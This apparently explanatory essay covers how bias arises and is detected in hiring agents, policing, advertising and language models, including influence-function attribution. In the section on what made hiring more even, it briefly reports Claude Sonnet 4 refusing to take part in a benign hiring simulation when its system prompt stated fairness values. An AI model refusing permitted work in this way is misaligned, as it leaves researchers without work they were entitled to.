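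Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise inferences from past results, and so are more likely to favour a group after an early success. This fits Claude 3 Haiku's score, which must have been below 0.23, slightly more even than random assignment and similar to what a model that ignored the feedback would get. The older model may have looked fair only because it learned little from the game.

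Another experiment gave the groups real differences. Each group had a 90% chance of success in its best class of jobs, and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Doubling the number of rounds to 80 made no difference. The researchers blame poor exploration, but even 80 rounds spread evenly would give only five results for each combination of group and class. A success rate measured from five results would typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and the best group was only 5 points ahead of the next, so probably no strategy would have done much better than guessing.

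### What made the hiring more even

Asking the models to reason before answering usually reduced stratification a little, but often not by a statistically significant amount. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, had little effect on most models. Telling the models to try to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, reduced stratification in some models but not reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when its system prompt included a statement of values such as equality and fairness.

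Paying for variety worked much better. In this version the mayor offers an extra bonus for each hire:

bonus = 1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in the same class of jobs)

The first Tufa given a job in a class earns a bonus of 1 point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Giving all ten jobs in a class to one group earns 2.9 bonus points, while dividing them as evenly as possible among the four groups earns 6.7. With this bonus, most models stratified less than random assignment would and less than people offered the same bonus, although Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased. The models could already spread the jobs evenly, but the original scoring did not reward them for doing so.

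Such a bonus is harder to justify when applicants really differ. In a version where each group was suited to one class of jobs, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires. An employer rarely knows which situation it is in, so it may be safer to reward exploration early, when there is little evidence about anyone, than to reward an even spread indefinitely.

More information about the applicants can also reduce stratification. In a similar game, models placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities. Adding each refugee's age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, adding education lowered it by 0.59, and adding both lowered it by 0.70. Hair colour lowered it by 0.25 and tattoo shape by 0.44. But the index measures only sorting by ethnicity, so a model that sorted refugees by age instead would get a better score, even though age is also a protected attribute.

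### Preferences that nobody had

A model can also acquire a preference by misreading a record of other people's choices. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone who wanted more money would choose the same way, so these choices do not show that people prefer Tenits.

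The models then chose between a lottery, which paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and a guaranteed payment in one currency. They took the guaranteed payment more often when it was in the currency people had reportedly chosen. The effect size was 0.72, fairly large by psychologists' standards. When the researchers swapped the two names, the models still favored the currency people had reportedly chosen. This preference weakened when the guaranteed payment was worth only half as much as the lottery, so the models gave some weight to the payment's value.

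In a companion experiment, people really had favoured one currency, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The effect was similar in size, though Yechiam and Tarabeih report it as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another. The models apparently responded to which currency people had picked and largely ignored the amounts. In its written answers, GPT-4o inferred a preference for the chosen currency in every case.

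The prompt's wording may have encouraged this mistake. The list of choices followed a sentence saying that people "tend to treat them differently," which a reader could reasonably take as a sign of a real preference. A version without that sentence would be a better test.

The same thing could happen with social groups, although the experiment did not test this. Suppose a company's files show that recruiters repeatedly chose men with five years' experience over women with three. The recruiters may have cared only about experience. A model that learned only from who was chosen would learn a preference for men, and might apply it to candidates with equal experience.

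In another experiment, the models were given a description of how people had gambled, and they copied the reported behaviour equally closely whether it came from 10,583 people or 43. This may also be relevant to the hiring game, where models formed strong impressions of a group from a few results.

The models copied a behaviour even when it was called a bias. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. After reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.79 times as much weight as gains, compared with 1.09 times when it had read no abstract. But it had been told to answer using only the information provided, so it may have been following instructions.

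### Patrols and adverts

The feedback loop in the hiring game ends with the conversation, but a loop in police records can continue for years, as Ensign and colleagues showed with a mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018).

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records list 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. The police send out one patrol a day. It has the same chance of finding a crime in either district, and every crime it finds goes into the records. If the police choose the district at random, in proportion to the records, then district A's expected share after the next recorded crime is

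0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

The expected split therefore stays at 60 to 40, however long the patrols continue. In any single run, the share will vary at first and then settle, usually between 50% and 70%. Thousands of new records do not reveal that the districts are equal, because the number of crimes found in each district depends on how often the police went there.

If the police always send the patrol to the district with more records, the error grows. District B never gets another patrol, so its count stays at 40. District A's share of all records rises to 80% after 100 more recorded crimes and to 96% after 900 more. Even if the police send patrols in proportion to the records, a district with slightly more crime than the other will eventually receive nearly all the patrols.

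Ensign and colleagues also proposed correcting for this by discarding more of the new records from places that patrols visit often. With a 60 to 40 split, the police would keep 40% of the new records from district A and 60% of those from district B. The expected additions are then equal, because 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6, and the split moves towards 50 to 50. Real records also include crimes that residents report. These reports do not depend on where patrols go, so they weaken the loop unless residents of one district are less willing to call the police.

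Online advertising can skew who hears about a job or a home, even when the advertiser asks to reach everyone. Platforms often try to get the most clicks for the advertiser's money. Suppose 1% of the men and 1% of the women who see a job advert click on it, but showing it to 1,000 women costs $10 and showing it to 1,000 men costs $8, because other advertisers compete harder to reach women. A click then costs $1.00 from a woman and $0.80 from a man. A system that buys the cheapest clicks will show the advert mostly to men, although the click data contain no difference between the sexes.

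Lambrecht and Tucker found this pattern in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), a study of an advert for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries. Over 20% more men than women saw it, and the researchers attributed the gap to the higher price of reaching young women.

Predicted interest can also skew who sees an advert. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali and colleagues ran job adverts on Facebook, targeting the same audience each time. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. This is a less clear case of a new bias, because the platform's predictions may have reflected real differences in what men and women had clicked on before. Both studies predate changes that Meta, Facebook's owner, made to its delivery of such adverts.

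### Where the evidence is

When a bias comes from a system's own choices, examining the original training corpus will not reveal the cause. It contains no explanation of why the Tufa became janitors in one game and doctors in the next. Testing a fresh copy of the model on a single vacancy would usually miss the bias too, because it would not have developed yet.

The evidence is in the log of the system's choices and their results. In the hiring game, an investigator could change the first failed Tufa doctor's result to a success and rerun the rest of the game many times. If the Tufa then got more jobs as doctors, the early failure was a cause of their exclusion. The replays would also show how much the later hires depended on chance.

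To make this possible, the operator has to record more than the final decisions. For a hiring agent, the log must include the applicants the agent passed over, the result of each hire, and any notes the agent carried from one conversation to the next. For patrols, it must include the probability of sending a patrol to each district, since the correction by Ensign and colleagues depends on it. For adverts, it must include the prices and predicted click rates at the time, which change constantly and nobody can reconstruct later from the advert.

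## Is bias easier to detect in a machine than in a person?

An investigator who suspects an AI hiring agent of bias can replay its log with one result changed and see whether it decides differently, but can't do this with a recruiter's past decisions. The investigator can ask the recruiter for reasons, whose value depends on how far people's explanations of their own decisions can be trusted.

### Asking people for their reasons

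Some people admit to prejudice. Kleinberg and colleagues cite the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, in which 28% of white respondents said it was acceptable to discriminate when selling a home. Other people would lie about their prejudice, especially in court. Bias is harder to detect in people who discriminate but sincerely believe they don't.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which something changed people's behaviour without their being able to report it. In one, people who feared snakes watched slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when a snake appeared. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds meant nothing, but they did not report being less afraid when asked. In another experiment,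 people wrote essays against their own views and then shifted towards the position they had argued. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a decision using a theory about what would plausibly have caused it. These explanations are therefore accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A manager with a rule against hiring women can report the rule, but a manager who believes in equal treatment will probably find race an implausible explanation for rejecting someone, and may leave it out without intending to deceive.

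The best-known experiment of this kind asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, and almost all denied that its position had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that this shows only that people misjudge the causes of a decision, not that they misperceive the process of deciding. Introspection may therefore still be a source of knowledge about the mind, but the objection doesn't help an investigator who wants to know whether race or sex was a cause of a decision.

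People are better at seeing bias in others than in themselves. According to *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* (2023), this asymmetry begins in childhood, appears across cultures, and affects decisions in medicine, law and human resources. A recruiter's colleagues may therefore be better at detecting the recruiter's bias than the recruiter is, if they have seen enough of the decisions.

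### Reading the records

An investigator can also look for a pattern in past decisions, but small employers rarely have enough of them. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that has hired ten people in five years for a job where 20 qualifications might matter. Few applicants will match on all 20, so nobody can tell whether the firm passed over an equally qualified person.

Police forces have far more records, but different ways of analysing them can give very different answers. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

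The usual analysis compares people who are alike in everything the officers recorded, including vague grounds for suspicion such as "furtive movements". It found a gap of only 3 to 4 percentage points. But some of those details correlate with race and poorly predict whether someone has a weapon, so adjusting for them hides part of the disparity. When the researchers adjusted only for each person's estimated chance of carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points. Their estimates could be wrong, because officers see things they don't write down and usually find out whether someone is armed only by frisking them. However, a large gap would remain even if the estimates were off by an average of half the overall rate at which frisks found weapons, which was 1.7%.

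Another common method, the outcome test, compares how often searches of each group find contraband. A lower rate for one group implies that officers search that group on weaker evidence, but this can be wrong. Suppose officers search everyone whose chance of carrying contraband is at least 20%. In group A, the chances are spread evenly from 0% to 40%, and in group B from 0% to 30%. Searches then find contraband 30% of the time in group A and 25% in group B, so the test indicates bias against group B even though the officers used one standard for everyone.

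*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) reports that the standard outcome test, applied to data from California police stops, indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the state's large agencies. The paper's alternative test also considers how often officers search each group. In the invented example, officers search half of group A and a third of group B. Group B has both a lower success rate and a lower search rate, so the new test does not flag bias against it. On the California data, the new test showed consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities.

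### Sending matched applications

A correspondence test avoids many of these problems. Researchers submit matched applications that differ only in a signal such as a name. In an example that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically African American names.

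Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger test to find out which companies discriminate. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They chose up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send four pairs of applications to each job. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

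Finding such a small gap takes a very large sample. A standard approximation for the number of applications needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the contact rate and d is the gap. The 16 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level of significance. With a contact rate of 25%,

n ≈ 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.021² ≈ 6,800

so the whole experiment needs about 13,600 applications. Because the gap is squared, a gap half as large would require four times as many.

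A single company received at most about 1,000 applications, or 500 from each group. By the same formula, that is enough to detect only gaps of about 8 points or more, nearly four times the average. Comparing applications for the same job helps somewhat, because employers contact applicants much more often for some jobs than for others. The researchers also used the results from all the companies to interpret each one. If many companies discriminate, a fairly large gap at any one of them is more likely to be real. They identified 23 companies that appeared to discriminate against Black applicants, using a standard under which about one of the 23 might be a false alarm.

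On average, men and women were equally likely to be contacted, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Gender gaps varied more between companies than racial gaps did. Yet the researchers could identify only one company that discriminated by gender, a clothing retailer that favoured women. Fewer companies seemed to discriminate by gender than by race, so a large gender gap at any one company was weaker evidence of discrimination.

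These results are good evidence that names affected who got a call, but they can't show whether a manager, a company policy or software was responsible. The researchers found that the gaps varied little depending on which outside firm ran a company's hiring website, so screening software probably does not explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

A test that ends with a phone call also misses anything that happens later. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Word, Zanna and Cooper in which white students interviewed job candidates. The students sat further from Black candidates than from white ones and gave them less time. Trained interviewers then treated other people the way the students had treated either Black or white candidates, and those who got the colder treatment performed worse. An employer who recorded only the candidates' performance would see a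 gap between Black and white candidates that the interviewers had helped to create.

An average gap also cannot prove that race changed any particular decision. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black defendant challenged his death sentence by citing statistics on race and capital punishment in Georgia. The US Supreme Court rejected the challenge because the statistics did not prove discrimination in his own case.

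### The argument for machines

Kleinberg and colleagues think that a well-regulated algorithm would make discrimination easier to prove. They consider screening decisions, in which someone chooses people from a pool, such as job applicants or defendants awaiting trial. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system that trains and the system that screens are separate.
2. The developer has to specify the objective, the inputs and the training data, and can keep a record of each.
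3. An investigator can rerun the screener with one feature changed.
4. An investigator can therefore divide a disparity among the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs, the training procedure and differences that arose outside the decision.

The first premise matters because it limits where bias can enter. Once people have chosen what the trainer should predict, and from which data, the trainer produces the screener mechanically. An investigator can concentrate on those choices without understanding every number inside the screener. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell in general what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and that one has to run it to find out.

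A manager may claim to have hired people who seemed like "good workers", but the developer of a hiring tool must specify which column of the data counts as good work. Suppose a firm trained its tool to predict punctuality and says it values punctuality above everything else. An investigator can compare this claim with years of performance reviews and promotions. If the firm has always rewarded sales instead, the claim looks like an excuse.

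A dishonest developer could hide a penalty for women in a hiring tool's code. To check, an outsider could train another tool on the same data to predict the same outcome. If the new tool is much more accurate, the developer may have tampered with the original or done a poor job. The outsider could also run the firm's training algorithm on invented data in which Black applicants are more productive than white ones. If the resulting tool still prefers white applicants, something in the training algorithm is probably causing the preference.

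The third premise lets an investigator test for bias in an individual case, which a correspondence test cannot do. Because a fixed scoring rule always gives the same file the same score, the investigator can score a file once under each name and know for certain whether the name changed that applicant's score. This takes two runs, whereas detecting an average gap among employers takes about 13,600 applications.

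But a test that changes only race misses indirect effects, and lending and medical tools rarely take race as an input, as Jung and colleagues point out. They give the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black workers, and the Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance. A program that applied this rule would pass the test. To find the problem, an investigator would need to know who lacked a diploma and how well people without one did the job.

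### Dividing up a disparity

The conclusion of the argument has a mathematical form. For any measure v, let D(v) be the difference between two groups' averages. Leaving out some of the original notation,

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

Here f is an applicant's true productivity, g is the outcome the firm chose to measure, h is the best prediction of that outcome from the available inputs, and t is the trained tool's score. Unlike the three-part split by Rambachan and colleagues, this one has a separate term for the choice of inputs.

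Kleinberg and colleagues mention a data-entry firm that measures workers' output by their hours at work instead of the amount of data they enter. This could put women at a disadvantage if they do more at home. With invented numbers, the gap between men and women might divide like this:

| What we average for each group | Gap | Amount added | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity, f | 2 points | 2 points | Differences that arose outside the decision |
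| Hours at work, g | 7 points | 5 points | Choice of outcome |
| Best prediction from the inputs, h | 9 points | 2 points | Choice of inputs |
| Score from the trained tool, t | 10 points | 1 point | Training procedure |

Half of the gap comes from measuring hours. An investigator who looked only for mistakes in the training procedure would find the cause of a tenth of the gap.

The equation is always true because everything on the right cancels except D(t). D(t) is the easiest term to measure, since anyone with the tool and a set of applications can calculate it. Calculating D(g) requires the recorded outcome for every applicant, including those the firm rejected and never saw at work. D(f) requires a measure of true productivity, and a firm that had one would probably have trained the tool on it. In the study of the health-care algorithm, the researchers could compare cost with illness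 only because the records included both.

### What has to be true first

Kleinberg and colleagues attach several conditions to their argument. An organisation must make the same kind of decision many times, or the trainer will have too few examples. The trainer, the screener and the training data must be "fixed, stored objects that can be inspected", and the organisation must disclose them to whoever investigates. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

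A search engine or an advertising platform may fail these conditions because it keeps retraining on new data and may not store enough to reconstruct how it worked on a given day. The authors suggest that new laws could require companies to keep the necessary records. US law already requires firms to record every transaction in swaps, a type of financial contract whose market the authors put at $400 trillion. The records that the lender Earnest agreed to keep in its settlement with Massachusetts are closer to what the authors propose.

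They also limit their claim to algorithms that learn from past cases to predict an outcome for a new candidate. In a footnote, they write that other kinds of algorithms and decisions "will require an independent analysis". Their paper dates from 2019, before people could ask a chatbot to rank résumés.

### Bias that people see more easily in a machine

People may also be more willing to see bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) describes experiments in which participants made decisions that race, gender or age might influence. There were nine experiments, and participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings, according to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. They then judged the bias in their own decisions and in those of an algorithm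 trained on them. They saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions, even when the two sets of decisions were identical and they had an incentive to answer honestly.

The participants most prone to the bias blind spot were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves. They were more likely to say that the algorithm had used irrelevant attributes such as race, but not more likely to say that it had used relevant ones such as user reviews. They were also more willing to correct decisions that they thought came from the algorithm.

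However, participants saw just as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's. The experiment therefore shows that people overlook their own bias, not that a machine's bias is easier to see than another person's. People can also be wrong that a decision is biased. If a label makes them see more bias in identical decisions, at least one of their two judgments must be wrong.

The result suggests that algorithms could be useful even if they never make a real decision. A company could train a model to imitate its recruiters, then show them what it learned. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest that the preference for men in Amazon's recruiting tool may have revealed something about the people who had done the hiring. They think training a new tool on a better measure of performance would perhaps have been more helpful than returning hiring decisions to those people.

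### Would the victims notice?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that automated discrimination is subtler and harder to detect than human discrimination. A prejudiced person may make a remark or show hostility, which can alert the victim, but an algorithm gives no such signal. It may also sort people into groups unlike any the law protects, or make decisions about people who don't know it exists. Discrimination cases in Europe have mostly started because something seemed intuitively wrong, so someone who suspects nothing has no reason to bring one.

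People may also react less strongly, and so complain less, when they learn that a machine has discriminated. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* (2025) describes research in which sexist hiring decisions caused less anger when an AI made them than when human recruiters did.

Much human discrimination is also invisible to its victims. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, 77% of the applicants with Black names heard nothing, compared with 75% of those with white names. No real applicant could have noticed that difference from one unanswered application. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an advantage for an investigator with access to the system, so both papers can be right. Bias in an automated system may be harder for victims to recognise but easier for experts to test for, so someone has to test the system without waiting for a complaint.

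Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard statistic for this purpose. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of those accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant way. If all applicants were compared together, without any such condition, the lender invented earlier would show a large disparity, because group B made up 62% of its refusals (800 of 1,300) and 29% of its approvals (200 of 700).

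If we compare only people in the same score band, the disparity disappears, because the lender approved everyone with a high score and refused everyone else. If we compare people with similar incomes instead, some of the disparity might remain. A computer can calculate the disparity for any comparison, but someone has to decide which comparisons are fair. Wachter and colleagues want European courts to keep making that decision case by case.

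### Can automation hide bias and multiply it?

*The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (Ajunwa, 2020) argues that automated hiring can reproduce inequality on a large scale while appearing neutral. Manuals for the hiring platform Unicru told employers to "clone your best people", which would tend to preserve the existing mix of staff.

Automation can also cause an applicant rejected by one employer to be rejected by others. Suppose someone has a 25% chance of a call from each of ten employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance of at least one call is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. If all ten use the same tool and threshold, they may all make the same decision, in which case the chance falls to 25%. A biased tool can therefore affect applicants throughout an industry, rather than only those who apply to one prejudiced manager's firm.

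But a repeated bias also leaves more evidence. If ten employers use the same tool, one test of it could reveal a problem that would otherwise require testing each employer separately. Ajunwa acknowledges in a footnote that Amazon's tool put the gender disparity into concrete numbers, which employment law might address. Women's more diffuse disadvantages at work, such as receiving fewer opportunities, are harder to bring before a court. However, the public learned about Amazon's numbers only because insiders spoke to a reporter.

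Ajunwa sees the main problem as legal. American courts tend to defer to employers, even those that use criteria as vague as "cultural fit", so a firm could record its objective perfectly and still face no challenge to it. Ajunwa therefore proposes that courts treat an employer's failure to audit its hiring platform and correct any disparate impact as initial evidence of an intent to discriminate. The proposal fits well with Kleinberg and colleagues' argument, because it would give employers a reason to run the tests that automation makes possible.

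### Can an investigator get past secrecy?

Another objection is that companies will not let anyone inspect their systems. Chander (2017), in *The Racist Algorithm?*, discusses the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's warning that trade secrecy protects algorithms from scrutiny and can conceal discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same problem in government, where agencies often buy tools from vendors who regard the details as valuable property.

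Chander replies that people should ask to see an algorithm's inputs and results rather than its code. A neutral-looking algorithm can discriminate even if everyone can read its code, because it learns from a society that discriminates. If the results are systematically discriminatory, people know enough to distrust the algorithm or redesign it.

This is a good reply when the aim is to detect a disparity. With the inputs and results alone, an outsider can compare groups and look for people with similar files who got different decisions. But the outsider can't retrain the tool to predict a different outcome, or tell how much of the gap comes from the training procedure. Both require the training data and the objective, which a vendor may be just as reluctant to disclose as the code. Courts or regulators could order the vendor to disclose them to an investigator without making everything public.

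### When people override the machine

Machines make few important decisions alone. A recruiter may ignore a tool's score, which leaves investigators with the kind of unreliable human explanation that automation was supposed to replace. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that a well-regulated system can log every override. An investigator could then check whether recruiters reject recommended women more often than recommended men with the same scores, for example 20% of the women and 10% of the men.

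The log would record where people intervened but not why, and it could miss bias in the recommendations they accept. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a study of hiring software, proposes that people follow biased advice more readily when it matches their own attitude to the group. A recruiter who dislikes immigrants might accept low scores for immigrants and question high ones, and the log would record only the questioning.

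People may also underestimate how much a biased system has influenced them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and a noisy one. The biased algorithm made them more biased by about as much as the accurate one made them more accurate, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

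An employer can separate the two influences better by asking recruiters to record a judgment both before and after they see the score. The change shows the effect of the score, and the first judgment is evidence about the recruiter. This takes more time, which is a drawback for an employer who bought the tool to save time.

### Which premises hold for a language model?

Suppose an employer gives résumés to a chatbot and asks which applicants to interview. The company that trained the model did so separately from this screening and did not design it for the employer's vacancies. The employer did not train it. The decisions depend on the model, the provider's hidden instructions, the employer's prompt and any notes from earlier conversations, so a change to any of these may change the decisions.

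The second premise is much weaker for a language model than for a prediction tool. None of a language model's training objectives defines a good employee, so an investigator can't ask whether the developer chose the right outcome to predict for the job. Jung and colleagues warn that generative AI used in hiring might favour some groups through vague ideas of "leadership" or "fit", without considering race or sex directly. The provider may have stored the training data, but the employer usually cannot inspect it.

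The third premise is the best supported. An investigator can change the name in a prompt and rerun it as often as the budget allows. Kline and colleagues sent about as many job applications as Born and colleagues ran queries in their salary audit, but the applications took 13 months of fieldwork and needed separate phone numbers and email addresses to keep each employer from noticing the experiment. A language model has no access to the previous résumé unless someone gives it a record.

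Two runs are not enough, however, because the answers vary at random. If a chatbot recommends an interview about 25% of the time, detecting a gap of 2.1 points takes 6,800 runs per name, the same number as in the experiment on employers. With an open model, an investigator can often avoid these repeated runs by reading the probability of "yes" directly.

The variation between wordings is harder to deal with. Suppose a model favours one group by 2 points on average, but the gap differs from one wording of the prompt to another with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if the investigator measures the gap perfectly for each wording, the number of wordings needed to detect the average is about

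8 × (5 / 2)² = 50

Running one prompt a million more times would not replace testing the other 49. But if the employer always uses the same prompt, the investigator can test only that one.

An outsider cannot apply the four-part division to a commercial chatbot. The division requires a chosen outcome, a fixed list of inputs and a repeatable training procedure, and the outsider has none of these. Estimating which documents contributed to an answer is a separate problem with its own methods.

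An employer could recover some of these advantages by making the task more like an ordinary screening decision. It could use one version of the model throughout, store every prompt and response, and have the model rate applicants separately on each job requirement. A written formula could then combine the ratings into a score. The ratings might still be biased, but an investigator could test each one to see which produced the gap.

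## Can a language model's bias be traced to particular data?

Researchers can sometimes show that a type of text contributes to a language model's bias, but can rarely identify the documents responsible. Tracing can mean finding a correlation between a corpus and a model, estimating which documents affected an output, or retraining the model on changed data to see whether the bias changes. These methods differ greatly in the strength of the evidence they provide.

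*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared political stances in the training data of open models with the models' own stances. The two correlated strongly, both in most base models and after post-training, which fits the idea that models learn their politics from their data. But the correlation alone shows only that the data and the models lean the same way. All the datasets leaned left, so there was no right-leaning one for comparison. Something else the datasets share, such as the education of the people who write most of the web, could also have shaped the models' stances.

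Retraining can show that a change in the data caused a change in the bias, as it did when Hu and colleagues removed partisan sentences from the tweets they used to train GPT-2. Estimating the data's effect without retraining gives weaker evidence, because the estimate is a prediction of what retraining would show and can be wrong.

### Estimating the effect of one document

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document in its corpus, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result. Take the earlier corpus of 1,000 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", of which 900 continue with "she" and 100 with "he". Suppose the model has a single parameter, q, the probability it gives to "she". The calculation has four steps:

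1. Train the model. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts a sentence, is −ln q for a "she" sentence and −ln (1 − q) for a "he" sentence. The average loss is lowest at q = 0.9.
2. Calculate the gradient for one sentence, meaning how fast its loss changes as q rises. For a "she" sentence this is −1 / 0.9, or −1.11.
3. Calculate the curvature of the average loss, meaning how sharply it bends upwards around q = 0.9. Here it is 11.1. The higher the curvature, the more firmly the whole corpus holds q in place.
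4. Divide the gradient by the curvature and by the number of sentences: −1.11 / (11.1 × 1,000) = −0.0001.

Removing one "she" sentence should therefore lower q by 0.0001. The exact answer is 899/999, or 0.8999, so the estimate is very good.

In a real model, the gradient ∇L is a list with one entry for each parameter, and the curvature H is a table with a row and a column for each. The influence of a training document z on an output z′ is

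∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The product H⁻¹ ∇L(z), divided by the number of documents, estimates how the parameters would change if z were absent. Multiplying by ∇L(z′) gives the resulting change in the loss on z′. A large positive score means that without z, the model would have assigned z′ a lower probability.

The table H is too big to use directly. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries and would take up about two million terabytes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, estimate that using it directly would take roughly Np² + p³ operations for N training examples and p parameters. Researchers therefore approximate H, for example by treating each layer of the model separately, or they ignore the curvature and compare only gradients.

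Even these shortcuts require a gradient for each document, so Bao and colleagues score only documents similar in meaning to the output. This makes the search practical, but they miss any document that shaped the output without resembling it.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model briefly on its own output, once to make the output more probable and once to make it less probable, and measure which training documents become easier or harder for the model to predict. Their method did better than earlier ones on influence measures, but they call attribution a "fundamental open problem".

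### Where the estimates go wrong

An influence function estimates the effect of a very small change in the training data, but correcting a bias usually takes a large change. To bring the nurse model to an even split, a developer would have to remove 800 of the 900 "she" sentences. The individual estimates add up to a fall of 800 × 0.0001 = 0.08, which would take q from 0.9 to 0.82. In fact q drops to 0.5, because each removal increases the influence of the remaining "she" sentences.

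The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers usually stop training a language model before that point. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the standard fixes make the formula computable but change what it estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

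Sindlinger and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining models. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test cases that only the model trained on all the data got right. For each case, they ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten were among the removed sentences.

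For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten did. For "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on that sentence, probably because the word "himself" is enough to find the answer. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, the best method reached 35% on one corpus and 26% on another.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". But for the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." An investigator who treated the highest-scoring documents as the source of a fact would often be wrong. Stereotypes are probably even harder to trace than simple facts such as a country's capital.

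*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one family of attribution methods may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For instance, a company accused of training on racist text could pick a method that ranks other documents as more influential.

### Finding the same words

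A simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool from Ai2, a non-profit research institute, that does this for three of its OLMo models. The tool highlights long, distinctive phrases in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches all the training data, including the data used in post-training, and responds within seconds.

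An exact match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. If the model writes "the nurse said she would be right back", the tool might find 40 documents with those words. Deleting all 40 would barely change how often the model calls a nurse "she" if thousands of differently worded sentences also do so. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire that "scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though she found the connection intuitive.

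Matching is even less useful when the bias lies in the difference between two ordinary answers. In the audit by Born and colleagues, a model might tell a man to ask for $90,000 and a woman to ask for $85,000. Both figures appear in many documents, and neither is biased on its own. The tool is better suited to a slur or an unusual false claim about a group, where finding the phrase in the corpus at least shows that the model could have learned it there.

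### Attribution applied to social bias

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on grammar and facts, not on social bias. Bao and colleagues also tested their method on facts, then applied it to the pretraining data of dolly-v2-3b, an open assistant with about three billion parameters, to explain its answers. They adapted the formula to account for fine-tuning, assuming that fine-tuning had changed the parameters only slightly. The same method could rank documents by their estimated influence on a stereotyped answer. The ranking would suggest where to look, but it could not show how the model would have answered without those documents.

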